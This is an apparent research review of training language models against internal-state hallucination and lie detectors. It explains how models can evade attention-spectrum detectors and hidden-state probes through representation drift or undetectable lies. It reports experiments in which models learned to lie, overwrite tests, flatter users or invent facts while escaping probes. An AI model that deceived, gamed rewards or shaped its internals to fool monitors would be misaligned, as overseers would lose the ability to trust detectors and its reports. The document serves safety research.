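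Binkowski and colleagues measured the size of the attention outputs at the tokens the probe relied on in Llama-3.2-3B. The difference in size between hallucinated and sound answers was largest in the middle layers, which also mattered most to the probe. This pattern held for grade-school arithmetic and factual questions, although some layers did not fit it. In both Llama-3.2-3B and the larger Mistral-Nemo, the probe's important inputs came from many layers, with the most weight on the middle and final ones. A model that altered active sinks in the middle layers would also disturb the later layers that the probe reads.

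This obstacle is smaller because only a few inputs matter much. The 38 sink scores that the sparse probe kept for arithmetic come from at most 38 of the model's 672 heads. More than 600 heads could change without directly affecting that probe's score, and some of them might compensate for changes in the heads it reads. The 204 scores kept for factual questions could come from up to 30 per cent of the heads.

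Binkowski and colleagues propose testing whether this correlation is causal by disabling heads or changing how sinks form. Their measurements show that, in the models as they stand, many of the sinks the probe relies on also affect the output, but not that a model needs these sinks to produce a false answer, or that their value vectors would stay long if training penalised the score.

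## What would fine-tuning or reinforcement learning against the detector reward?

Whether training would push a model towards such changes depends on how it uses the detector's score. If the score is a term in the loss, training pushes the attention weights directly towards values that the detector treats as harmless. Using the score as part of a reward instead makes well-scored answers more probable, and attention changes only as a consequence. If the detector computes that reward by reading a frozen base model rather than the model in training, the reward depends on the answer only through its text. Whichever model the detector reads, the reward can still favour lying if enough lies escape detection.

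### A loss term pushes on attention directly

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer might minimise L_text + λS, where L_text is the usual loss on the example answers, S is the detector's score on them, and λ sets the weight of S. Because the example answers are fixed, the model can lower S only by changing the internal quantities the detector measures. This may help, for instance if the model attends more to a source document. But S can fall just as far if the model's attention changes and it still invents as much as before.

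The gradient gives the direction of the change. Take one token in one head, and let Aᵢ be its attention to token i and gᵢ the rise in S per unit of that attention. Softmax computes the attention weights from match scores, and the rise in S per unit of match score i is

Aᵢ(gᵢ − Σⱼ Aⱼgⱼ).

In the four-token example from the earlier sections, the largest LapEigvals eigenvalue, 0.133, belongs to the second token. Suppose S rises one for one with this eigenvalue. Three tokens can attend to the second token, so each unit of attention it receives from the last token adds 1/3 to S.

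| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Last token's attention** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Gradient for the match score** | −0.053 | 0.080 | −0.013 | −0.013 |

Training moves each match score against its gradient. It lowers the last token's match with the second token and raises its matches with the other three, with the largest increase for the first. In Llama-3.1-8B, a text of 200 tokens has about 20 million match scores, and the loss can provide a gradient for each. Training can't adjust every score independently, because the same parameters produce them all, but the gradients give far more detailed guidance than a single reward per answer.

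Reinforcement learning can put direct pressure on attention if a developer adds a term for this to the usual objective. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Reinforced Attention Learning*, where they trained a model to answer questions about images and videos. Their term pulls the final layer's attention towards the patterns behind well-rewarded answers and pushes it away from the patterns behind poorly rewarded ones. This worked better than the usual objective alone. The rewards came from correct answers and correct formatting, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a detector.

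### A reward works through the sampled answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such term. In its basic form, it changes the parameters in the direction

(R − b)·∇log π(y | x),

averaged over sampled answers y to a prompt x. R is the answer's reward, b is the average reward, and ∇log π(y | x) is the direction that most increases the log of the answer's probability. The reward enters only as a number. If the detector reads the live model, changing the parameters also changes the score of a given text, but the formula leaves this effect out. A loss term includes it.

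Sampling also cannot reveal how a change in attention alone would affect the score. Two identical answers to the same prompt, from the same version of the model, have identical attention and therefore the same score. So training can favour one attention pattern over another only when the two come with different text.

The training signal also weakens when the answers receive similar rewards. For rewards of 0 or 1, *VICO* (2026) derives a signal proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that earn the reward. This product is 0.25 when half the answers earn the reward and about 0.01 when 99 per cent do. A detector that flags almost nothing therefore has little further influence on training, whether the model has become truthful or has learned to evade detection.

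To see how internal quantities can change anyway, it helps to split the change in a model's average detector score into two parts. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, do this for any measurable trait with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs].

Here T is the trait's average value, s is its value for one answer, Δs is the change in that value, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The first part, selection, comes from changes in how often the model gives each answer. The second, transmission, comes from changes in the trait's value for the same answer.

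Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability, and a detector scores them 0.8 and 0.2, for an average of 0.5. An update changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6. It also alters the model's attention, which lowers the first answer's score to 0.7. The new average is 0.40. The shift in probability toward the second answer (selection) accounts for 0.06 of the drop, and the first answer's lower score (transmission) accounts for 0.04.

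The equation could be used to sort the outcomes of training against a hallucination detector, though Soubki and colleagues did not study such detectors. Greater truthfulness and semantic evasion both count as selection because they change what the model writes. Representation drift counts as transmission.

Their experiments show that selection can spread a trait that nobody rewards. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer beside each question, and rewarded only correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow almost every suggestion, including wrong ones in a separate test. When they were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, it didn't learn to do this. An attention pattern that happened to accompany highly rewarded answers could presumably spread in the same way.

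The experiments provide less evidence about transmission. Soubki and colleagues tracked internal features at layer 12 and trained only the later layers, so training could not change the features of a given text. A detector that reads every layer lacks this protection. Wong and colleagues found representation drift when an ordinary penalty came from a probe on the model being trained, even though the reward formula doesn't directly push for drift. A feedback loop may explain this. An update that makes a false answer more probable also alters how the model processes it, and if this happens to lower the detector's score, the answer receives a higher reward the next time it appears.

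Some drift may occur without an incentive. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that when a coin toss decides each reward, the model's expected behaviour can still change even though the gradients average to zero.

Han, Shan and colleagues (2026) have already used a model's attention maps as a source of reward, in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*. They trained a network to score attention and hidden states, giving higher scores to those from correct solutions to mathematics problems. During reinforcement learning, the average score rose quickly at first and then more slowly. The model also solved more problems, so at least part of the effect was useful. But the network scored the model as it was being trained, so the rise could reflect better solutions, altered attention or both. Han and colleagues retrained the network at intervals because the model's attention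 kept changing.

### A frozen reader removes one incentive

A developer can instead pass each answer to a frozen base model and run the detector on that model's attention. The parameters used to compute the reward then stay fixed, so the reward depends only on the prompt and the answer. Suppose the trained model's attention changes so that running the detector on it would give a made-up prize in a biography a score of 0.2 instead of 0.9. The frozen model's attention to the same text doesn't change, so the score used for the reward stays at 0.9, and the trained model can increase its reward only by changing what it writes.

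*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for a probe that rewards a model for writing problems of suitable difficulty. *Features as Rewards* also uses a probe to reward a model, but to reduce hallucinations. It reports that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but adds that further training might change this.

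The argument rules out only one route to a higher reward. The model can still find false statements that the detector can't catch from the frozen model's attention, which is semantic evasion. It can also exploit features of the text that are unrelated to truth. Wolf and colleagues found that training against a single fixed probe led their model to write about a narrow range of topics. They reduced this narrowing by using the lowest score from several probes. Answer length would be an obvious feature to exploit against an attention-spectrum detector, since sink scores depend on it.

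Training can also move the model's writing far from the answers used to fit the detector. The frozen model then reads text that it would rarely have written itself, and the detector's error rates may differ on such text. The trained model's own attention can still drift as a side effect of other learning, so a good score from the frozen model doesn't show that the detector would work on the trained one.

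A frozen reader's score is also useless as a loss term when the example answers are fixed, because the score is then constant and its gradient is zero.

### When lying pays

Suppose an undetected lie earns 2, the truth earns 1 and a detected lie earns −1. These values come from Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, who used them to simulate raters who prefer a lie unless a detector exposes it. If the detector catches a share d of lies, the average payoff of a lie is

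2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

This is more than 1 only when d is below 1/3, so lying increases the average reward only if the detector catches fewer than one lie in three.

| Share of lies caught | Average payoff of a lie | Payoff of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 1 |
| 33.3% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | −0.7 | 1 |

The calculation assumes that true answers never set off the detector. If a share f of them did, and each false alarm also took 2 points from the model's score, a true answer would score 1 − 2f on average. The break-even detection rate would rise to (1 + 2f)/3, which is 40 per cent when one true answer in ten sets off an alarm.

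The break-even detection rate is higher still when honest attempts often fail. In the programming task that Wong and colleagues used, a program earned a reward of 0.5 for being valid code and 3 more for passing its tests. A model could cheat by overwriting the tests, and each alarm from the detector subtracted 3. An undetected cheat therefore earned 3.5 and a detected one 0.5. Honest attempts succeeded about 35 per cent of the time and, with false alarms on one in ten, earned about 1.25 on average. If the detector catches a fraction d of cheats, cheating earns 3.5 − 3d on average. On these figures, that is more than honest attempts earn until the detector catches three cheats in four.

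### Why a high detection rate is not enough

The detection rate is an average over the lies the model told when the developer tested the detector, and training can change which lies it tells. Suppose 80 per cent of a model's false biographies contain made-up prizes and the rest contain made-up dates, and the detector catches 95 per cent of the prizes but only 10 per cent of the dates. Overall it catches 78 per cent, and the average reward for a lie is −0.34. But the average reward for a made-up date is 1.7, which is more than the reward for the truth. Reinforcement learning makes individual answers more or less probable, so it favours the dates even though the average lie is rewarded less than the truth. If the model switches entirely to dates, the detection rate falls from 78 to 10 per cent with no change to the detector or the frozen model.

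This may help explain why lying became the norm in Cundy and Gleave's experiment when the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies, a threshold more than twice the break-even rate.

If the detector reads the model as it trains, the detection rate can also fall for lies that the detector used to catch. Suppose the detector raises an alarm at scores above 0.5. If training lowers the score of a sentence about a made-up prize from 0.9 to 0.2, the reward for that sentence rises from −1 to 2. A break-even calculation made before training may therefore no longer hold, and the developer would have to measure the detection rate again as the model changed.

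### Exploration and the detector's share of the reward

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model actually samples. Soubki and colleagues make the same point about traits, which can't spread if no available answer shows them, even if the reward would favour them. If a model tells a certain undetected lie once in 100 answers, a group of 16 answers will include it about 15 per cent of the time. Even a lie that appears once in 10,000 answers would turn up about ten times in a run as large as Wong and colleagues' programming run, which sampled 256 answers at each of 400 steps. Whether a few appearances are enough to reinforce the lie depends on how strongly each one changes the model. Methods that learn only from a fixed set of answers explore less, because the model can't try new lies and see which ones escape detection.

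In runs by Wong and colleagues, when the detector's penalty made up a larger share of the reward, the models cheated less but their representations drifted more. The researchers measure this share by dividing the average size of the penalty by the average size of the other rewards early in training, so a penalty averaging 0.3 and other rewards averaging 1.5 give a share of 0.2.

Even with a small weight in the reward, the detector's score can almost entirely determine which answers training favours when those answers tie on the task. GRPO, the method that Wong and colleagues used, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and often divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Suppose four answers earn the same reward for the task, and their detector scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. After the division, the first three count as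 0.58 and the last as −1.73, and these values are practically the same whether the detector's weight is 1 or 0.01.

Han and colleagues avoid this by adding their attention score after the division, and by leaving it out when the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong. They still warn that the score can outweigh the reward for correct answers if its weight is too large. The evidence is mixed. When they raised the weight from 0.3 to 0.5, average accuracy fell from 42.5 to 39.7 per cent on one set of competition problems, but stayed at 61.8 per cent on a larger set.

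### What KL regularisation restrains

KL regularisation changes the objective from R to R − β·KL, where KL measures the shift in output probabilities and β sets its price. If training reaches the best possible result, each answer's probability is proportional to

π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is its probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model tells the truth 99 per cent of the time and otherwise tells a lie that the detector always misses. With payoffs of 1 and 2, the formula gives:

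| β | Share of lies after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

A rare lie stays rare under strong regularisation but becomes the usual answer when regularisation is weak. The values of β in this table depend on the scale of the payoffs, so they aren't comparable with those in published experiments. Regularisation only keeps the trained model close to the reference model, so it doesn't prevent lying if the reference model is already dishonest.

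The KL term doesn't discourage a change in a model's attention spectrum that leaves its output probabilities the same, whatever the value of β. This follows from the formula, but the experiments described here did not test it on attention spectra. Han and colleagues argue that rewards should cover attention as well as text, because different attention matrices can give identical head outputs in long texts. The same fact suggests that a model could sometimes satisfy a reward for attention without changing its text.

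KL regularisation indirectly restrains changes in attention that alter the output. It should therefore protect a detector that relies on sinks with long value vectors more than one that relies on sinks with little effect on the output.

KL regularisation doesn't penalise a change in the attention spectrum that leaves the model's output probabilities the same, but training still has to produce that change. The basic reinforcement-learning formula also depends only on output probabilities, so a reward doesn't push the model towards a parameter change that leaves the probability of every sampled answer the same. A loss term that includes the detector's score can. Changes of spectrum that leave the output intact are therefore a more direct risk with a loss term than with a reward, where they would have to arise as side effects. This can happen in practice because common training algorithms rescale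 the gradient for each parameter, which can move the model in directions that the reward alone would not.

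## What happened when hallucination detectors were used as rewards?

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with an attention-spectrum detector's score as its loss or reward. Developers have generally tested these detectors on finished models. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), for example, defines its detector, which uses the eigenvalues of a symmetrised attention graph, for a frozen model. The available evidence comes from experiments with other scores computed from attention, and with probes that read hidden states. In the most detailed experiment, a language model trained on the scores of hidden-state probes made fewer false claims, and the probes still worked reasonably well afterwards. Later work from the same company suggests that this result depends heavily on how the score is used in training.

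### Training with scores computed from attention

*MHSA* offers the closest substitute for the missing experiment. It trains a corrector network to change a model's attention so that a hallucination detector does not flag the model's answers. The detector uses the amount of attention the answer gives to each part of an image, in every head, and does not compute eigenvalues. The model that answers the questions stays frozen.

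The researchers tested the corrector on yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. They also trained versions without some of the terms in its loss, which favour a low detector score, small changes to attention and the right answer:

| Terms in the corrector's loss | F1 |
|---|---|
| No corrector | 85.55 |
| Small changes only | 83.11 |
| Detector and small changes | 84.18 |
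| Right answer and small changes | 88.51 |
| All three | 92.97 |

Without the right-answer term, training against the detector did not improve the answers. We would expect this if the corrector had found changes in attention that lowered the detector's score without affecting the answer, but the evidence is weak. The comparison reports only F1, not how far the detector's score fell. A difference of one or two points may also mean little, because a corrector trained only to keep its changes small, which should have almost no effect, scored 2.4 points below the model with no corrector. The detector term did help when combined with the right-answer term.

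In image captioning, the detector's score was useful without the right-answer term. On one set of photographs, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture fell from 16.4 to 9.2 per cent. Recall, the share of objects in the picture that the captions mentioned, also fell slightly, from 86.6 to 83.3 per cent. When the researchers removed the limit on the size of the changes, the share of invented objects fell to 4.4 per cent, but recall fell to 72.6 per cent.

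The scoring network that Han and colleagues used as a reward for mathematics depended on attention. When they shuffled the attention, the network's accuracy at ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one fell from 78.6 to 62.5 per cent for the smaller of two models. Adding the score to GRPO raised the average share of correct answers from 33.4 to 34.8 per cent for that model, and from 45.5 to 45.7 per cent for the larger one. These gains are small, but they were measured by checking the answers, not by the score. Han and colleagues report no test for evasion. The reward also made answers 22 per cent longer for the smaller model and 8 per cent shorter for the larger one, and a change in length can by itself shift an attention-spectrum detector's score.

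A reward can also favour a pattern of attention without using a detector. *ChronoVision* (2026) rewards a model for concentrating its attention on a few parts of an image. The reward is 1 when all the attention falls on one part and 0 when the model spreads it evenly. The model can earn this reward by concentrating on the wrong part, so the system's other two rewards have to favour the right part.

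Several other systems use attention or hallucination detectors in ways that don't test for this kind of hiding. *AttnSR* (2026) and *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) use attention to decide how much credit each part of an answer gets, but the reward comes from the task. *COMPASS* (2025) uses an attention-based detector to adjust heads as the model writes, without training the model. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a hallucination detector's verdict in the training reward, but the detector reads the image and the text, not the model's internals.

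### Training a model to correct its own claims

*Features as Rewards* reports the most detailed experiment with a hallucination detector that reads a model's internals. Researchers at Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, trained Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT. They asked it for long, detailed answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro then picked out the checkable claims and looked each one up on the web. About 23 per cent of the roughly five million claims were unsupported, and each answer contained about 65 claims on average.

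The researchers used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's hidden states. One locates claims in the text, and another estimates the probability that a claim is false. The other two grade the model's attempts to deal with a false claim. The probes use their own attention mechanisms to combine the hidden states of different tokens, but they don't read Gemma's attention matrices.

Suppose Gemma's biography of Mandela contains a made-up graduation date. The first two probes flag the date if its estimated probability of being false is at least 0.7. Gemma then receives a separate prompt that presents the biography as a student's work and asks whether to maintain, retract or correct the date. Gemma writes 32 responses, and the probe for retractions or the probe for corrections grades each one. Reinforcement learning then makes responses with higher grades more probable.

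Before training, Gemma stood by 39 per cent of its false claims, and only 15 per cent of its attempted corrections fixed the error. Retractions were easier, and 69 per cent of them withdrew the right claim. To stop the model from retracting everything, the researchers gave a retraction at most about two-thirds of the reward for a correction. They also adjusted the reward during training to aim for six corrections to every four retractions. An unreadable response received a reward of −0.2. A response received no reward if it was too vague, or if the model said it was correcting or retracting a claim but in fact stood by it.

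The probes scored the responses from the hidden states of the frozen base model, so the trained model could not raise its reward by changing its own hidden states. The researchers also used KL regularisation. Training ran for 360 steps with 32,768 responses per step, nearly 12 million in total.

This reward covers only the model's responses to flagged claims. It does not penalize the model for putting a made-up date in a biography, as a developer might first think to do. The probes that find false claims determine what the model practises on, but their scores are not part of the reward. If the trained model writes more truthful biographies, it must have carried over something it learned from correcting flagged claims.

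### What the 58 per cent consists of

The trained system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure includes help from the probes while the model was writing. Whenever they flagged a claim, the model wrote 32 responses. The system took the most common choice among maintaining, retracting and correcting, then used the response of that kind with the highest probe score. It inserted corrections and retractions into the answer, and the model carried on from there. The reduction has three parts:

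| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without help | 10 |
| The model makes fewer false claims after reading its own corrections | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve false claims already made | 13 |

Only the first part of the 58 per cent reduction is a change in the model's unaided writing. The largest part depends on inserting corrections into the text, which can work without training. When the researchers gave the original model the same monitoring and let it insert its own corrections, the reduction was comparable to the 31 per cent that the trained system achieved without inserting any. So most of the 58 per cent is not evidence that the reward made the model itself more truthful.

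The 10 points are better evidence because Gemini measured them by checking claims on the web, so the model could not have produced them just by scoring well on the probes. The trained model also didn't become vaguer. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9 per cent of the time. Scores on standard tests hardly changed, apart from a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU. When the system inserted corrections, the number of claims fell to 59.1, so a little of the larger reduction may come from making fewer claims.

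Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so if it tends to miss a certain kind of false claim, the probes would learn to miss it too, and the final evaluation would not catch it. The researchers checked samples of the labels by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely but does not rule out a subtle one.

### Did the probes still work on the trained model?

The researchers checked the two grading probes by running them on the trained model's hidden states instead of the frozen model's. With each model's hidden states, the probes helped choose the best of 32 responses, and Gemini judged whether the chosen response had fixed or properly retracted the false claim. The success rates were almost the same, which suggests that the probes still ranked responses about as well as before, though the researchers tested only one training run.

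A test of ranking can miss a shift that affects all responses alike. Suppose three responses score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 on the frozen model and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 on the trained one. The highest-scoring response is the same, so the success rate doesn't change. But a developer who accepts any response above 0.5 would accept two in the first case and one in the second. The test therefore supports using the probes to choose between responses more strongly than it supports using them with a fixed threshold.

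In a second check, the researchers tested the probes that locate and classify false claims, which they had never trained the model to satisfy or evade. With inserted corrections, 85 per cent of the claims the probes flagged in the trained model's answers were false, and the probes caught 56 per cent of all the false claims. Without corrections, these figures were 88 and 61 per cent.

The classifying probe could have had a recall of 56 per cent in the test without being much worse than in validation, where its AUROC was 0.94. AUROC covers every possible threshold, while the precision and recall are for a single threshold of 0.7, which the researchers had not tuned for this test. If the scores of true and false claims follow two bell curves of equal width, and a quarter of the claims are false, an AUROC of 0.94 and a recall of 56 per cent imply a precision of about 90 per cent, not far from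 the 85 per cent in the test.

The test conditions also differed. In validation, the classifying probe ran on the original model's hidden states, and Gemini marked the start and end of each claim. In the later test, the classifying probe ran on the trained model's hidden states, and the other probe located the claims. If that probe misses a false claim, the classifying probe never scores it, so recall falls even if the classifying probe is as accurate as before. Isolating the effect of training would require comparing the original and trained models with the same two probes at the same threshold.

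### How much this shows about hiding

*Features as Rewards* shows that a probe can serve as a reward for millions of graded responses without the model learning to satisfy it at the expense of the truth, as far as an outside grader can tell. The researchers caution that more optimisation might change this, and they have some reason to. The share of false claims the model fixed was still rising when training stopped, so the experiment does not show what happens once the model has little left to gain from better corrections.

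The experiment also did little to reward hiding, since the reward came from a frozen reader and was given for repairing false claims rather than for making them undetected. We can't tell how much the frozen reader mattered without a matching run in which the probes graded responses from the live model.

An attention-spectrum detector would probably be a worse source of reward than the classifying probe, because the probe's AUROC of 0.94 is higher than any published for LapEigvals.

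Wolf and colleagues got a similar result when they used a frozen probe to reward a model for writing problems of suitable difficulty. For one type of programming problem, the share of suitable problems rose from 10.1 to 20.0 per cent. They measured this by having another model attempt the problems, so the probe's score reflected a real improvement.

### The same score with and without a gradient

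*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison missing from the earlier work, though for cheating instead of hallucination. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. A file the model had been told not to open contained the exact target. The researchers could see directly whether the model opened the file, so they did not need a probe to measure cheating.

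With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from opening the file in about 15 per cent of attempts to opening it in all of them within ten updates. The researchers then subtracted from the reward a score for prohibited actions, computed from the hidden states of a single layer. In one version, the score came from the model being trained and affected only the reward. In another, the training algorithm could also follow the score's gradient, as with a loss term. In the last, the score came from a separate frozen model.

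All three versions nearly eliminated the cheating, and by the end the model solved 96 to 98 per cent of the puzzles honestly. The improvement carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on, which had a similar forbidden file. The untrained model opened that file in 30 per cent of attempts, compared with at most 0.4 per cent for the three trained versions.

The effects on the detector were very different. Fel and colleagues gave each trained model the same text to read, written by the original model, and tested whether the original probe could still recognise prohibited actions. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on prohibited and permitted actions, where 0.5 is guessing) started at 0.98. After 150 updates with the gradient, it had fallen to 0.57. Without the gradient, or with the frozen reader, it was between 0.87 and 0.90.

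This is strong evidence that a loss term and a reward have different effects. The text was the same for every model, so the fall to 0.57 must come from changes in how the model represented it. The model had also stopped cheating, so one training run can both improve behaviour and make a detector unreliable. The smaller decline with the frozen reader shows that a detector can lose accuracy even when the model gains nothing by evading it. When the researchers fitted a new probe to each trained model, its balanced accuracy was 0.97 to 0.98, so the hidden states still contained the information, but the original probe no longer read it correctly.

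Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained two models to stop giving harmful answers. The models were Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B altered to rarely refuse requests. The table shows how harmful their answers were on a scale from 0 to 1, how many harmless requests they answered, and the AUROC of a probe fitted before training.

| Model and training | Harmfulness | Harmless requests answered | AUROC of original probe |
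|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.73 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Mistral, gradient through score | 0.21 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Mistral, reward from live model | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Mistral, reward from frozen model | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Llama, before training | 0.72 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Llama, gradient through score | 0.30 | 90% | 0.52 |
| Llama, reward from live model | 0.02 | 80% | 0.85 |
| Llama, reward from frozen model | 0.03 | 86% | 0.85 |

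The rewards reduced harmful answers more than training with the gradient did and damaged the original probe much less, but the models then refused up to a fifth of harmless requests. This comparison is less clean than the one with number puzzles because the gradient version also used a different kind of probe. Having the detector read a frozen model preserved the original probe no better than having it read the model being trained. In these experiments, training without the score's gradient mattered more than which model the detector read.

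## What happened when probes were used to penalise lying and cheating?

Training against a probe has produced mostly honest models in some experiments and models that lie in nine answers out of ten in others. Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to help label training data. Whether the model became honest depended mainly on how many lies the detector caught, how freely the training method explored and how closely KL regularisation held the model to its starting point. Wong and colleagues penalised cheating with a probe on the model being trained. The model first learned to cheat in ways the probe missed, and later its hidden states changed as well. One of their tasks, writing biographies, tested hallucination directly, and there the probe hardly helped.

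### A lie detector that helps to label training data

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 invented conversations. In each one, a user asks an AI assistant about background information it has been given, some of it awkward. Each conversation comes with two prepared answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no. Cundy and Gleave call an answer deceptive only if it directly contradicts the background information. These lies therefore concern facts the model has been given, whereas a model that makes up a graduation date may not have learned the real one.

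The detector is a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's middle-layer hidden state at the end of the answer. It was fitted to 5 per cent of the dataset and reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the rest.

Cundy and Gleave then simulated a developer with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie to the truth, and expensive reviewers recognise lies. The expensive reviewers see only the answers that the detector flags. This arrangement produces the payoffs used in an earlier section: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. If the truth has payoff Rₜ and the lie has payoff R_d, the reviewers choose the truth with probability

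exp(Rₜ) / (exp(Rₜ) + exp(R_d)).

They therefore choose an undetected lie over the truth 73 per cent of the time, and a detected lie 12 per cent of the time. (Cundy and Gleave's paper prints 5 per cent for the second figure. The formula gives 12, and so do Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a follow-up from the same group.)

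Cundy and Gleave used these choices in two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the fixed pairs to make the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so. GRPO needs a score for answers that no reviewer has seen, so they first trained a reward model, a separate network that learns to score any answer from the reviewers' choices. The model in training then wrote eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO trained it towards those with the highest scores.

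The detector had finished running on the original model's hidden states before training began, and the reward model received only the text. As with a frozen reader, the trained model could not increase its reward by changing its own hidden states.

### When lying took over

GPT-4o labelled the trained models' answers as deceptive or not, and its labels matched human labels 91 per cent of the time. The table compares three of the trained models with the original.

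| Model | Lies caught during labelling | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | n/a | 22% |
| Trained with GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| Trained with GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| Trained with DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly as detection got worse. Models were mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90 per cent of lies, but deception exceeded 85 per cent in runs where it caught fewer than about 70 per cent. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed under 25 per cent at realistic detection rates. The original model lied in 22 per cent of its answers, so a rate near 25 per cent is no improvement.

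Exploration probably explains most of the difference. A model that lied as often as the reviewers preferred lies would lie in 23 per cent of its answers if the detector caught 82 per cent of lies, and in 38 per cent if it caught 57 per cent. The DPO model in the table is somewhat below 23 per cent. The GRPO model, at 93 per cent, is far above 38 per cent, because it could try many answers and learn which kinds of lie scored well.

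It could learn this only if the reward model had been trained on enough undetected lies to recognise them. The reviewers' data contained 58,500 lies. A detector that catches 57 per cent leaves about 25,000 undetected, and one that catches 95 per cent leaves about 2,900. Cundy and Gleave also trained a stronger reward model, which learned from the exact payoffs instead of the reviewers' noisy choices. It recognised about 55 per cent of undetected lies when the detector caught 70 per cent of all lies, and about 35 per cent when the detector caught 88 per cent. Between those two detection rates, deception fell from about 90 to 25 per cent. Cundy and Gleave doubt that weaker recognition alone can explain so large a fall. But the stronger reward model generally led to more deception at a given detection rate, so some of the honesty in the main runs arose because the reward model had not learned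 which lies the detector missed.

KL regularisation mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 68 per cent, weak regularisation led to around 90 per cent of answers being undetected lies, though many were repetitive and unnatural. Stronger regularisation reduced deception towards zero. At a detection rate of about 91 per cent, the strength of regularisation made much less difference, and with DPO it made almost none.

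In the run with 93 per cent deception, nearly every answer scored below the threshold used in labelling, but many of the lies still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

### Larger models and unfamiliar lies

Cundy and Gleave could not say whether their results would hold for larger models, because a larger reward model might learn a detector's gaps from fewer examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the GRPO experiment, with a slightly different algorithm, on Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. When the detector caught 99 per cent of lies during labelling, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34 per cent for the smallest model to 14 per cent for the largest. These shares include some lies that the labelling detector would have flagged, because they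 use a stricter threshold for raising an alarm. At lower detection rates, larger reward models did learn to prefer undetected lies more strongly, but larger models also lied less before reinforcement learning began, and KL regularisation compensated by keeping them close to that starting point.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also fitted a new probe to the hidden states of the trained 8B and 70B models. It gave the same rates of undetected deception as the probe on the original model. The trained models' hidden states evidently still separated lies from truth, but a new probe can't show whether the original probe would have worked on them.

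Detectors were much less reliable on a dataset they had not been fitted to. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector to catch 90 per cent of the lies in DolusChat and counted how many truthful answers it flagged. For Llama, a detector fitted to DolusChat flagged 0.3 per cent of truthful answers, and one fitted to simple true and false statements flagged 14 per cent. For Qwen models, detectors fitted to another deception dataset flagged between 43 and 67 per cent.

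In a small test in the same study, the detector separated lies from truth almost perfectly when the model was told to lie, but did little or no better than chance when the model lied without being told to. This result is more worrying for hallucination detection, because a model that invents a date in a biography hasn't been told to do so either.

### Three tasks that invite cheating

Wong and colleagues ran the probe during reinforcement learning, on the model being trained. They trained Qwen3-4B ten times in each setting, with a different random seed each time, which mainly changed the order of the training data. Each task had a loophole, but no prompt told the model to use it.

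| Task | What earns reward | How the model can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Valid code that passes its tests | Overwrite the tests |
| Medical questions | Full reward for agreeing with a physician, half for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion | Flatter the patient |
| Biographies | Detail, accuracy and quality, with detail counted twice | Invent facts |

Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in all ten programming runs. Wong and colleagues then added a penalty from a probe trained on other datasets of deceptive behaviour. Most runs still ended in cheating, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems honestly than the untrained one. A penalty from Qwen3 235B, a language model that read and judged the text, gave only slightly better results.

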